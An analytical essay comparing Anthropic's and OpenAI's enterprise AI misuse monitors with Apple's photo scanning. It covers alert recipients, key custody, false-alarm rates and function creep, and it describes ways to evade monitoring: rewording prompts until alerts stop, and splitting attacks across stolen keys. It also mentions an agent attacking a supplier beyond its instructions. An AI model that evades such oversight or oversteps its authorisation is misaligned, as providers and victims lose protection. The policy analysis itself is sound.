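OpenAI's design starts the same way. The model answers the bank's question, and the existing checks cover only that request. The bank must provide storage that it controls, and automated systems then look for patterns across the conversations. OpenAI wants to catch people who keep probing the safeguards or disguise an attack as routine research, as well as agents that continue after being told to stop. In that last case, nobody at the bank has done anything wrong, and the bank has good reason to want the alert. The Next Web reports that the system is for eligible business and API customers, so it doesn't affect people on personal ChatGPT plans.

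OpenAI's system differs from Anthropic's mainly in how it handles a flagged conversation. The bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets a signal with only a category and a severity, such as "cyber, high". OpenAI's staff don't see the conversation, but they can use the signal to decide whether to take action against the account.

The bank can look up the conversation in its own logs. If it disagrees with OpenAI's decision, it can appeal and choose to share the relevant text. It can also share text to explain legitimate work or to help investigate confirmed abuse.

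This protects privacy until there is a dispute. Suppose the bank's own testers asked the three questions while checking its defences. OpenAI can't tell them apart from a thief whose questions had the same category and severity. If it restricts the account, the bank's best way to contest the decision is to hand over the prompts. A law firm might be unable to do that without breaking a duty to its client. The customers with the strictest secrecy rules, who most wanted the system, are therefore likely to have the weakest appeals.

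According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the technology analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI left the investigation to the customer and kept the alert. This comparison was out of date a week later, because Anthropic's new system leaves the investigation to the customer and sends the customer the alert too. There is no published description of anything that goes to Anthropic, so it may now see less than OpenAI.

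OpenAI also has ways to take back some of what it has given up. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after written notice. It then has two other arrangements:

- **Private Retention:** OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Automated systems can check the logs, but OpenAI rules out human review unless the law requires it.
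- **Safety Retention:** If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers have flagged, and its staff may read it.

Under these arrangements, a run of severe signals could justify keeping a customer's future conversations, even though OpenAI can't tell from a category and a severity what happened in past ones. The customer gets advance notice, which is fair to honest customers but also gives dishonest ones time to stop or move elsewhere.

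In August, OpenAI said it was also developing storage on its own infrastructure with keys that the customer controls. Private Retention may be the finished version, but in describing its data controls, OpenAI mentions only encryption and not who controls the keys. If OpenAI controls them, a bank can't cut off access by itself and has to trust OpenAI's staff to follow the ban on human review.

The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies. OpenAI scans images when a customer submits them and keeps any that the classifier flags so that its staff can review them. This is the part of the system that most resembles Apple's plan, since a person at the company looks at the image and may report the customer to others. But OpenAI scans the image on its own servers, after the customer has sent it.

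### How software reads encrypted records

Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." If the data is encrypted with the bank's keys, the detection software needs some way to read it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained in its announcement how this works.

Products that Anthropic and OpenAI already sell show one way to handle customer-held keys. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a setup in which the customer creates a key in its own cloud provider's key service, and Anthropic uses that key to encrypt the data it stores. The usual technique is envelope encryption, in which software encrypts the records with a data key and then has the key service encrypt ("wrap") the data key with the customer's master key. To read the records later, the software sends the wrapped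 data key to the service, which decrypts it and sends it back without releasing the master key.

OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes the same technique and tells customers to give OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with their key. Anthropic says that the customer's cloud logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the customer's key. Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour of the customer disabling the key.

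The new monitoring systems may well work in a similar way. Anthropic warns customers that their cloud company will charge them for reading stored data and for moving it out of storage, which suggests that the monitor fetches old records as well as checking incoming text. In that case, keeping records "under your own keys" protects them less than a casual reader might think. The bank can see how often someone uses the key, and it can cut off access, though the monitor would then stop working too. It can't hide the text from the software while the monitor is running, because the software has to read the text to check it.

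OpenAI argues that its staff can't read content in the customer-key version because they have no copy of the keys. The argument holds only if employees also can't make the program that decrypts the content copy or display it. Anyone able to change that program could use it to read the text without ever holding a key. OpenAI may have good controls to prevent this, but keeping the keys from staff is not enough by itself.

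Confidential computing could supply the missing premise. The analysis would run in a sealed compartment like the one that holds Gemini at customers' sites, and a chip would sign a statement identifying the program running there, which is called remote attestation. OpenAI is interested in this approach. Tetali, the head of its Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can give stronger guarantees than a policy can. But Tetali calls this an open area of exploration and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. The talk isn't evidence that Private Safety Processing works this way.

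A provider could also avoid rereading old conversations by storing data derived from them, such as short summaries or risk scores. Gogia makes the general point that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. If the provider kept summaries on its servers, "zero data retention" would be misleading even if it deleted every prompt, because the summaries would preserve what the prompts meant. A one-sentence summary of a merger plan could be as sensitive as the plan itself. Before trusting either system, a bank should therefore ask what the monitor stores from one day to the next and where.

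### How the systems differ from Apple's plan

The five questions about monitoring give quite different answers for the two AI systems and for the photo scanning that Apple proposed in 2021.

| Question | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Apple's 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does detection run? | Automated systems of Anthropic, or of Amazon or Google on their platforms | OpenAI's automated systems | On the phone, then on Apple's servers once an account has 30 matches |
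| Who holds the records? | Customer, in its own cloud storage | Customer; under Private Retention, OpenAI | Owner has the photos; Apple has the uploaded photos and vouchers |
| Who sets the rules? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Apple, with lists from child-safety organisations |
| Who receives the alert? | Customer, without prompts or responses | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Apple, then NCMEC; the owner isn't told of a match |
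| Who can act? | Customer investigates; whoever runs the model can refuse service | Customer investigates; OpenAI can restrict the account | Apple closes the account; police can investigate |

In both AI systems, as in client-side scanning, one party designs a check on records that belong to another. Neither is client-side scanning in the strict sense, because the model runs on a provider's servers and receives every prompt in readable form.

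**The customer is a firm.** At the bank, the security team holds the records and someone else types the prompts. The team therefore has no motive to protect a thief with a stolen key, and usually none to protect a colleague who is planning a crime. Anthropic and OpenAI can usually treat the holder of the records as an ally, whereas Apple had to design its iPhone scanner against the phone's owner, who was also the person being searched. Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs depend on this alliance, so they are poorly suited to cases where the firm's own managers are behind the misuse.

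**The alert goes to whoever holds the records.** Apple hid matches from the phone's owner so that offenders couldn't learn how to avoid detection. Anthropic and OpenAI send alerts to the customer because the customer can interpret them. A false alarm is much less frightening when it reaches a colleague who knows that testers are working on the firewall this week than when it reaches the police. But anyone who can see the alerts learns what triggers them, so a dishonest member of the security team could try different wordings until the alerts stopped.

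**The monitor detects behaviour.** Apple could publish a checksum of its list of known images and an estimate of the error rate. A system that checks whether a week of questions looks like an attack has no such list, so a customer can't easily check what it flags or notice when that changes. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement gives a false-alarm rate.

Apple's method of waiting for many matches also works less well here. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, and an employee has 1,000 conversations a month. That employee would average 0.1 false flags a month, and if errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 13 million. But errors won't be independent for someone whose job is testing the bank's defences. If one in twenty of that person's conversations looks like an attack, the monitor will produce about 50 flags every month. A threshold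 filters out random errors but not the repeated false flags on people whose honest work resembles a crime, so someone who understands the work still has to review the flagged conversations.

**Customers agree to monitoring by contract.** A bank, for example, can bargain over the terms. By contrast, European governments have tried to require scanning by law, and Apple's plan would have applied to everyone who used its photo storage. Anthropic changed its retention rule within three months because large customers disliked it. Apart from the temporary exceptions, customers can't opt out of monitoring on the most capable models, but they can buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model themselves.

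The banks wanted privacy and control, while Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell to them and also to catch attackers. The system they negotiated serves all of these aims reasonably well. But the other company in the example, whose software has the weakness that someone asked about on Monday, had no part in the negotiations, and neither announcement includes a provision for warning it.

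## Who receives the alert, and what happens when the customer is the wrongdoer

Under both new systems, the bank's own security team receives the alert about the three questions. Whether it should depends on who asked them. It also depends on what "seeing misuse" means, because the phrase covers several abilities that need not belong to the same people:

- reading the prompts and responses
- learning that a monitor has detected something
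- knowing whether anyone investigated the alert or simply ignored it
- being able to do something about it

The bank's security team has all of these abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse service, but neither has described a way to find out whether a customer investigated. OpenAI, which learns each alert's category and severity, might become suspicious if the same account kept producing severe cyber alerts. But it would receive the same signals from a bank that had investigated and found its own testers at work as from a bank where nobody had looked at the alerts.

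### Four explanations for the bank's alert

**A thief has the bank's key.** Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole an AI access key while breaking into a company and then used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. To the provider, the thief's activity looks like the rightful owner's. The bank can find out by asking the employee who holds the key, and can then cancel it.

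Even when the customer is honest, a thief who stole its key during a break-in may still be inside the network where the alerts arrive. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Someone with that much control could probably delete an alert before anyone read it, so the customer also has a reason to want a copy kept elsewhere.

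**An employee is planning a crime.** The bank knows what the person's job is, can talk to their manager and can suspend them. This may not work if the employee is on the security team or is senior enough to put pressure on it. Companies already have this problem with fraud, and they usually have a separate department, such as internal audit, check the first one.

**An AI agent has exceeded its instructions.** Suppose the bank told an agent to test the bank's own website, and the agent moved on to a supplier's. The bank knows how much authority it gave the agent and can switch it off. It has to act quickly, because agents can make several requests a second and an alert from Friday night may be useless by Monday morning. Once the agent has broken into the supplier's systems, the bank still wants to stop it but might prefer that the supplier never found out.

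**The bank's managers ordered the misuse.** A customer is complicit when its management orders or tolerates the misuse. An alert sent only to a complicit customer warns the wrongdoers that the monitor has detected them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that commercial spyware vendors and state-aligned actors used Claude to build surveillance systems. A spyware vendor's security team won't report this use, because spyware is the company's main product.

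| Who is behind the misuse | Does the customer want to stop it? | What happens if only the customer gets the alert | What an outside recipient could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen key | Yes | Customer cancels the key, if it reads the alert in time | A copy the thief can't delete; links to attacks on other customers |
| Rogue employee | Usually | Customer investigates and disciplines the employee | A check if the employee controls the alerts |
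| Agent exceeding its instructions | Yes | Customer stops the agent | Warning to an outside victim |
| Complicit customer | No | Wrongdoers learn that the monitor has noticed them | Possibly the only honest investigation |

Providers can reduce the last problem by screening their customers. Both companies offer these systems only to eligible organisations, and a known spyware vendor would presumably not qualify. Screening works much less well against a respectable company with one dishonest division, or a government agency that considers its work proper.

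### Should the customer be the reviewer?

Anthropic still thinks human review is useful, because a person can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. According to Help Net Security, customers objected to who did the reviewing. A bank or a drug company already has staff with the training and clearance to read its restricted material.

The customer also knows things that aren't in the conversations. In a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. A provider's reviewer who read those conversations would have seen the same story. At a real security firm, a manager could check whether anyone had booked the test. But this works only if the manager is honest, because attackers who control the account would confirm their own story.

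Critics of customer-only review point out that even a fairly honest company has a conflict of interest. If a bank learns that an employee used its AI account to break into a competitor, it may prefer to dismiss the person quietly, since a report could lead to a lawsuit. Defenders can reply that companies already investigate misuse of their phones and email, and nobody expects the phone company to listen in, though I don't think the comparison holds for AI agents.

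A provider whose model does most of the work in a crime has a better claim to know about it than a phone company, which only carries a call. A model may do that much, since Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign.

Critics also object that nobody outside the customer's organization checks whether anyone reads the alerts. At a small firm with no security team, alerts could go unread for months.

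### What a view across accounts has shown

The third objection is that no single customer can see an attack spread over many accounts. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigations.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the September 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

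Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is too fast for a person. In the ten days after detecting the attack, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and authorities.

A monitor could have noticed the speed of the requests without reading any text, so this case is weaker evidence for keeping prompts than it might seem. But a count of requests doesn't identify the victims. To warn the victims, somebody had to read what the attackers were doing, and the attackers would not have passed on a warning.

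The second case is in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. They ran several projects side by side:

- breaking into companies' systems
- mapping foreign governments' networks
- looking for unknown flaws in security products
- writing and testing malware
- collecting public military documents

Some of these projects are normal jobs. Security companies look for flaws in products every day, and anyone may read public documents. Anthropic saw from the projects' shared tools, infrastructure and campaign records that one team was running them all. The team took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

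The report shows what analysis across sessions can establish once a group has been noticed. Anthropic's investigators learned that one operator in this group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. Customers dislike such analysis because a provider that can find this out about a spy could find out similar things about a bank's employees. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic first noticed the group, so it can't show that analysis across sessions led to the discovery.

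A third example involves many more accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Anthropic says the purpose was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, or about 850 a day per account. That rate might not look strange for one busy business, so the pattern is obvious only to someone who can see thousands of accounts together.

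All three accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. They describe selected successes, and nobody can count the attacks Anthropic missed. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse in the 2026 report involved less capable models than those covered by the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic credits the stronger models' safeguards. It could be right, but the report would look the same if Anthropic had failed to detect misuse of those models. Even so, these cases are good evidence that serious attackers use several accounts and divide up their work. This pattern is harder to see when each customer holds its own records.

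### Ten real alerts among ten thousand

Whoever receives the alerts will mostly receive false ones. To use invented numbers, suppose customers have 10 million sessions with a model, of which 10 are misuse. The monitor detects 99% of misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent sessions.

- **True alerts:** 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- **False alerts:** 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- **Chance that an alert is true:** 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand

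The monitor is very accurate, but innocent sessions outnumber misuse by a million to one. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one person would need nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, to check all of the approximately 10,000 alerts.

Customers can divide this work easily. If the sessions are spread evenly over 1,000 customers, each gets about ten alerts, or less than two hours of checking. But at least 990 of them will never see a real alert. After a year of false alarms, a sensible employee may start closing alerts without reading them closely.

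A second automated check could filter out some false alerts. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about ten true alerts and ten false ones would remain. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because two models may well flag the same innocent conversation. The second check also needs access to the text, so it has to run wherever the customer's records are.

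Counting alerts by user also helps catch a careless attacker. A user with 1,000 innocent sessions would average one false alert and, if errors are independent, would have about a one-in-nine-million chance of ten or more. An attacker who ran all ten misuse sessions from that account would stand out. But if the attacker used ten stolen keys, with one session on each, each account would show about two alerts, and about a quarter of innocent users would have at least that many.

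### What a category and a severity can justify

If OpenAI suspended every account after one alert, it would punish about a thousand innocent users for every guilty one, given these invented numbers. A severity label improves the odds. If the monitor marked 90% of true alerts as "high" but only 1% of false ones, about 9 of the 109 alerts marked high would be true, or one in twelve. Those odds are a good reason to ask questions, but not to close an account.

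How far a provider should go depends on how bad it would be to restrict an innocent customer and how bad it would be to let real misuse continue. If a suspicion has a one in twelve chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent is more than about eleven times as bad as the harm of wrongly restricting someone. A short pause on hacking-related requests could easily meet this threshold. Cutting off a hospital's whole account usually wouldn't, unless the suspected misuse was something like work on a biological weapon.

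A fair provider would therefore start by asking the customer to confirm in writing that somebody had investigated. If severe alerts continued without a credible explanation, the provider could limit first the kind of request that triggered them, and then the whole account. It could also use information it has without reading prompts, such as a sudden jump in the bill. These steps would not stop a complicit customer with a good cover story, but they would force that customer to lie in writing, which may matter later if a whistleblower comes forward.

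### What Microsoft learned without reading the data

Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military unit show how much a provider can do without seeing a customer's content. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

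Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had never looked at the ministry's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. These contained evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some subscriptions.

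So a provider can act against a powerful customer without reading its data or receiving an alert. But Microsoft needed someone to tell it where to look. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Without those sources, Microsoft might have mistaken the storage bills for ordinary business from a large customer.

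The method also works better for some kinds of misuse than others. Storing a huge archive of phone calls raises the bill noticeably, while asking three questions about breaking into a company adds almost nothing to it.

Cutting off one service may not stop the activity, either, because a provider can't control what its competitors accept. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes The Guardian's report that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to move the data from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

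### When the customer is a government

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic went further, because the customer rejected the provider's right to set any limits. In autumn 2025, the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the department's use of Claude and to allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

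In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

In August, the California court found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

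Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That concern is compatible with the California court's finding that Anthropic couldn't shut down or alter a model once the department had it, because training can make a model refuse a request that nobody at Anthropic knows about. Training is therefore one of the few controls that remain when the provider can no longer see how the model is used, and the appeals court treated it as a legitimate reason for a customer to distrust the provider.

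Neither ruling establishes that the department used Claude for surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing, so this evidence doesn't justify calling it a complicit customer. The dispute was about who decides what counts as misuse, which makes it almost impossible to negotiate alerts to the provider. The department complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive had confirmed that the company had no objection. The department would almost certainly hold a stream of alerts against a supplier too.

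On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, a provider risks losing the customer if it insists on limits, and has no technical means of finding out how the customer uses its model if it gives way.

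### Who else could receive the alert

If the provider is the wrong recipient and the customer may be dishonest, a third party could receive some of the alerts. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement provides for this, but parts of the idea have precedents.

An **independent reviewer** could examine disputed cases. Microsoft used a law firm for this, and Anthropic planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both times, the company under scrutiny chose the reviewer, and the review started only after the problem was known. Customers originally objected to outside organisations having access to their secrets, and a standing reviewer would be one more. Customers would accept a reviewer more easily if it read only a few conversations and owed them a professional duty of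 secrecy.

An **industry body** would be better at connecting attacks on several customers. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped design Anthropic's system. If a group stole keys from three banks, such a body could compare the alerts and notice the connection. The banks might not need to share prompts, since details such as an attacker's internet address could be enough. This approach would work well against thieves but poorly against complicit customers, because the body's members would be judging each other and might be slow to accuse one of their own.

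A **public body** is more independent of the customer and the provider. Anthropic has let government institutes in the US and the UK test its safeguards and credits them with improvements, but testing safeguards is much less intrusive than receiving alerts about named companies. With the invented numbers above, a regulator that received every alert would get about 10,000 reports on innocent sessions. It would also be no help if the suspected wrongdoer was the government itself.

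**Sealed alerts** could limit what any of these recipients see. Apple's photo-scanning plan kept its results unreadable until an account had 30 matches, and an AI monitor could send encrypted alerts that nobody could open below a threshold. A fixed threshold wouldn't work for whole companies. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a bank with a million sessions would average 1,000 false alerts and cross a threshold of 30 every time, while a firm with 1,000 sessions would average one and almost never cross it. Raising the bank's threshold to match its size still wouldn't reveal ten real alerts, because the number of false alerts would vary by about 30 in either direction by chance.

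Counting unanswered alerts would probably work better. The customer would close each alert with a short reason, and the outsider would see only how many alerts stayed open and for how long. The outsider could then detect neglect without seeing any prompts. A complicit customer could still close alerts dishonestly, so the outsider would also need to inspect a random sample of the closed ones.

If a complicit customer falsely closed ten real alerts and the reviewer opened one in ten closed alerts, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Across all the customers in the example, the reviewer would also read about 1,000 innocent conversations. A law firm might accept that if the reviewer was another lawyer bound by secrecy, but would probably refuse if the reviewer worked for the AI company or the police.

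## Function creep: how a monitor comes to be used for other purposes

A bank might agree in 2026 to monitoring for a few serious harms, such as cyberattacks and weapons work. Some years later, the same system might also look for leaks to journalists, or for staff who use the model to apply for jobs elsewhere. This kind of expansion was one of the main things critics of phone scanning feared.

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year complained of function creep, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change to what a data-processing system is supposed to do that is both "imperceptibly transformative" and contestable. A change is imperceptibly transformative if it looks like one more small step but turns the system into something different. It is contestable because the people who accepted the old system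 never got to debate the new one.

Function creep differs from planned expansion, which people can argue about beforehand. For example, when Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule, it announced that the rule would also apply to future models of similar capability. Function creep also differs from abuse. If an engineer reads a bank's prompts to trade on a merger, the engineer breaks the rules, but the system's intended purpose doesn't change.

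Planned expansion can still turn into function creep. If Anthropic kept the same capability threshold while ordinary models improved, the rule would eventually cover nearly every model that people want to use. A precaution meant for dangerous models would then become a normal condition of using AI, even though the policy had not changed.

Some critics think the term "function creep" is misleading. Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that creep is normal for algorithmic systems, because companies build them to be repurposed, and that calling it an exception gives a false impression of control. This is largely true of AI models. But it still matters whether the people affected agreed to a change, and Koops's definition keeps attention on this question.

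### Four ways to spread

A monitor can spread in at least four ways:

- **New targets:** It looks for something else, such as copyright infringement as well as cyberattacks.
- **New recipients:** Its alerts go to someone else, such as the police or a manager.
- **New groups covered:** It checks people whom it previously left alone.
- **New uses of stored records:** Someone uses the logs for another purpose, such as a lawsuit or a performance review.

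Sweden's surveillance laws show how function creep can happen over decades, as the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In the 1970s, Sweden allowed courts to authorise preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it could not deport. This usually affected no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s, a committee called further exceptions "out of the question". But in 2007, the government extended preventive surveillance to a much wider group, citing the old law as a precedent.

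Naarttijärvi also describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose stays the same but the protections weaken. The 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that someone would commit a serious crime. Officials found this hard to satisfy, and in 2015 a "significant risk" became enough. A similar rollback in an AI monitor might lower the threshold for alerts. This would attract much less attention than adding a new target, because the published list of harms would stay the same.

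### The argument from phone scanning

The critics' argument against phone scanning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once the scanner exists, adding a target is cheap.
2. Powerful people and institutions will ask for new targets.
3. The person whose phone is scanned cannot see the rules.
4. Therefore the limits will not hold.

In 2021 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described Apple's plan as "a fully built system just waiting for external pressure", according to Fortune's *Apple is trying to assuage critics of its controversial software update*. Ross Anderson, summarising the work of Abelson and colleagues, predicted who would apply the pressure. Someone would ask for help finding missing children, which would be hard to refuse. China's government would want to know who had pictures of the Dalai Lama, and copyright lawyers would go to court.

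Apple said at the time that it would refuse, but it sounded much less confident two years later. In August 2023 a new campaign group, the Heat Initiative, asked the company to revive its plan. In its reply, Apple (2023) warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences". Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning for one type of content could create a desire to search other messaging systems, and that a design for one government could lead to demands from others. He also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity.

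Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) contrasts Apple's letter with the company's earlier promise to refuse government demands for new targets. The letter is good evidence because the company that designed the system had come to share its critics' main worry. But Apple was also defending an unpopular decision to drop the plan, and the letter doesn't mention any government that had asked for a new target.

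*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) gives experimental evidence that a monitor can contain hidden rules. Its image-matching models found copies of known images, as advertised, but also secretly recognised one chosen person's face. They typically flagged 67% of new photos of that person, compared with about 1% for ordinary models, and did the official job just as well as the ordinary models. In a test of the complete system, both kinds wrongly flagged about 2,800 images per million, so the error rate wouldn't have raised suspicion.

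To activate the hidden purpose, the supplier needs to add only one image to the list, and that image can look like an ordinary abuse image. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could discover this by testing photos of the target, but the auditor would have to know whom to look for. The attack also requires a supplier who controls the model, can add to the list and sees the flagged photos. Results varied a lot among the ten people they tried. The researchers show what a dishonest supplier could do, but they don't suggest that any supplier has done it.

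Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is a prediction about politics. A limit has to survive every attempt to change it. For example, if a limit had a 95% chance of surviving each year, it would have a 36% chance of surviving twenty years (0.95²⁰). But some limits last. Sweden's limit held for over thirty years, and EU negotiators have provisionally removed encrypted messages from their scanning law after four years of pressure to include them.

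### Adding a target to an AI monitor

AI makes it even easier to extend a monitor to new purposes. A scanner that uses a hash list can find only images already collected. Abelson and colleagues note that machine-learning scanners can also find new material of the type they were trained on. If the monitor is a language model that follows written instructions, adding a new target may take only one more sentence in those instructions.

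Someone still has to check the false alarms. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 0.1% error rate produced about 10,000 false alerts in 10 million sessions. If the provider added four more targets, each with the same error rate and wrongly flagging different sessions, there would be about 50,000. At ten minutes each, checking them would take over 8,000 hours. Customers do this work under the new systems, so they would have good reason to complain. A provider could avoid the complaints by sending the new alerts only to itself, so customers should ask it to promise them every alert about their own accounts.

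A company could plausibly extend its monitoring to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic already looks for distillation, and stopping it clearly protects the company's business. But Anthropic justified the 30-day rule by citing jailbreaking, espionage and data extortion. Suppose it used the same records to find a bank that was training a small in-house model on Claude's answers. Anthropic might call this a safety measure, but the bank would probably see it as an attempt to protect market share. A word as broad as "misuse" is therefore a poor limit on how the records can be used.

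### The newspapers that wanted the chat logs

The best evidence that powerful parties will ask to use logs for other purposes comes from a copyright case. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted it to keep ChatGPT conversations that might show copying. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them. Four months later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it.

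OpenAI asked the court to reconsider the order and lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses using the API without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve.

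The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also go on preserving logs from accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains that the publishers listed.

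The publishers also asked to see conversations and obtained an order for 20 million of them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers. OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this proposal and Stein upheld her decision. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs.

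The court did give users some protection. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material.

This was a new use of stored records, and the provider's promise to delete them didn't prevent it. The demand came from newspapers, which few people would have considered a top surveillance threat. It is an imperfect example of function creep, because the two sides argued over the change in court instead of it happening unnoticed, and the logs were ordinary chat records, not the output of a misuse monitor.

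Under zero data retention, the bank could choose to keep no copies of its prompts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems require it to store them, so anyone who sues the bank may ask for them. The bank is still better off than if OpenAI held them, because it would receive the demand itself and could send its own lawyers to oppose it.

None of this evidence shows a government demanding that an AI monitor look for people such as protest organizers. In the best-documented case of government pressure on a provider, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the department wanted fewer restrictions rather than more. Apple's fear about governments may still prove correct for AI, but for now the evidence about lawsuits is much stronger.

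### The bank can see more than its staff

The premise about hidden rules is weaker for the bank than for a phone owner. The bank can't inspect everything the monitor has learned to look for, but it has some chance of noticing a change because it receives the alerts and can compare them with its contract. It would notice, for example, if the alerts suddenly concerned copyright.

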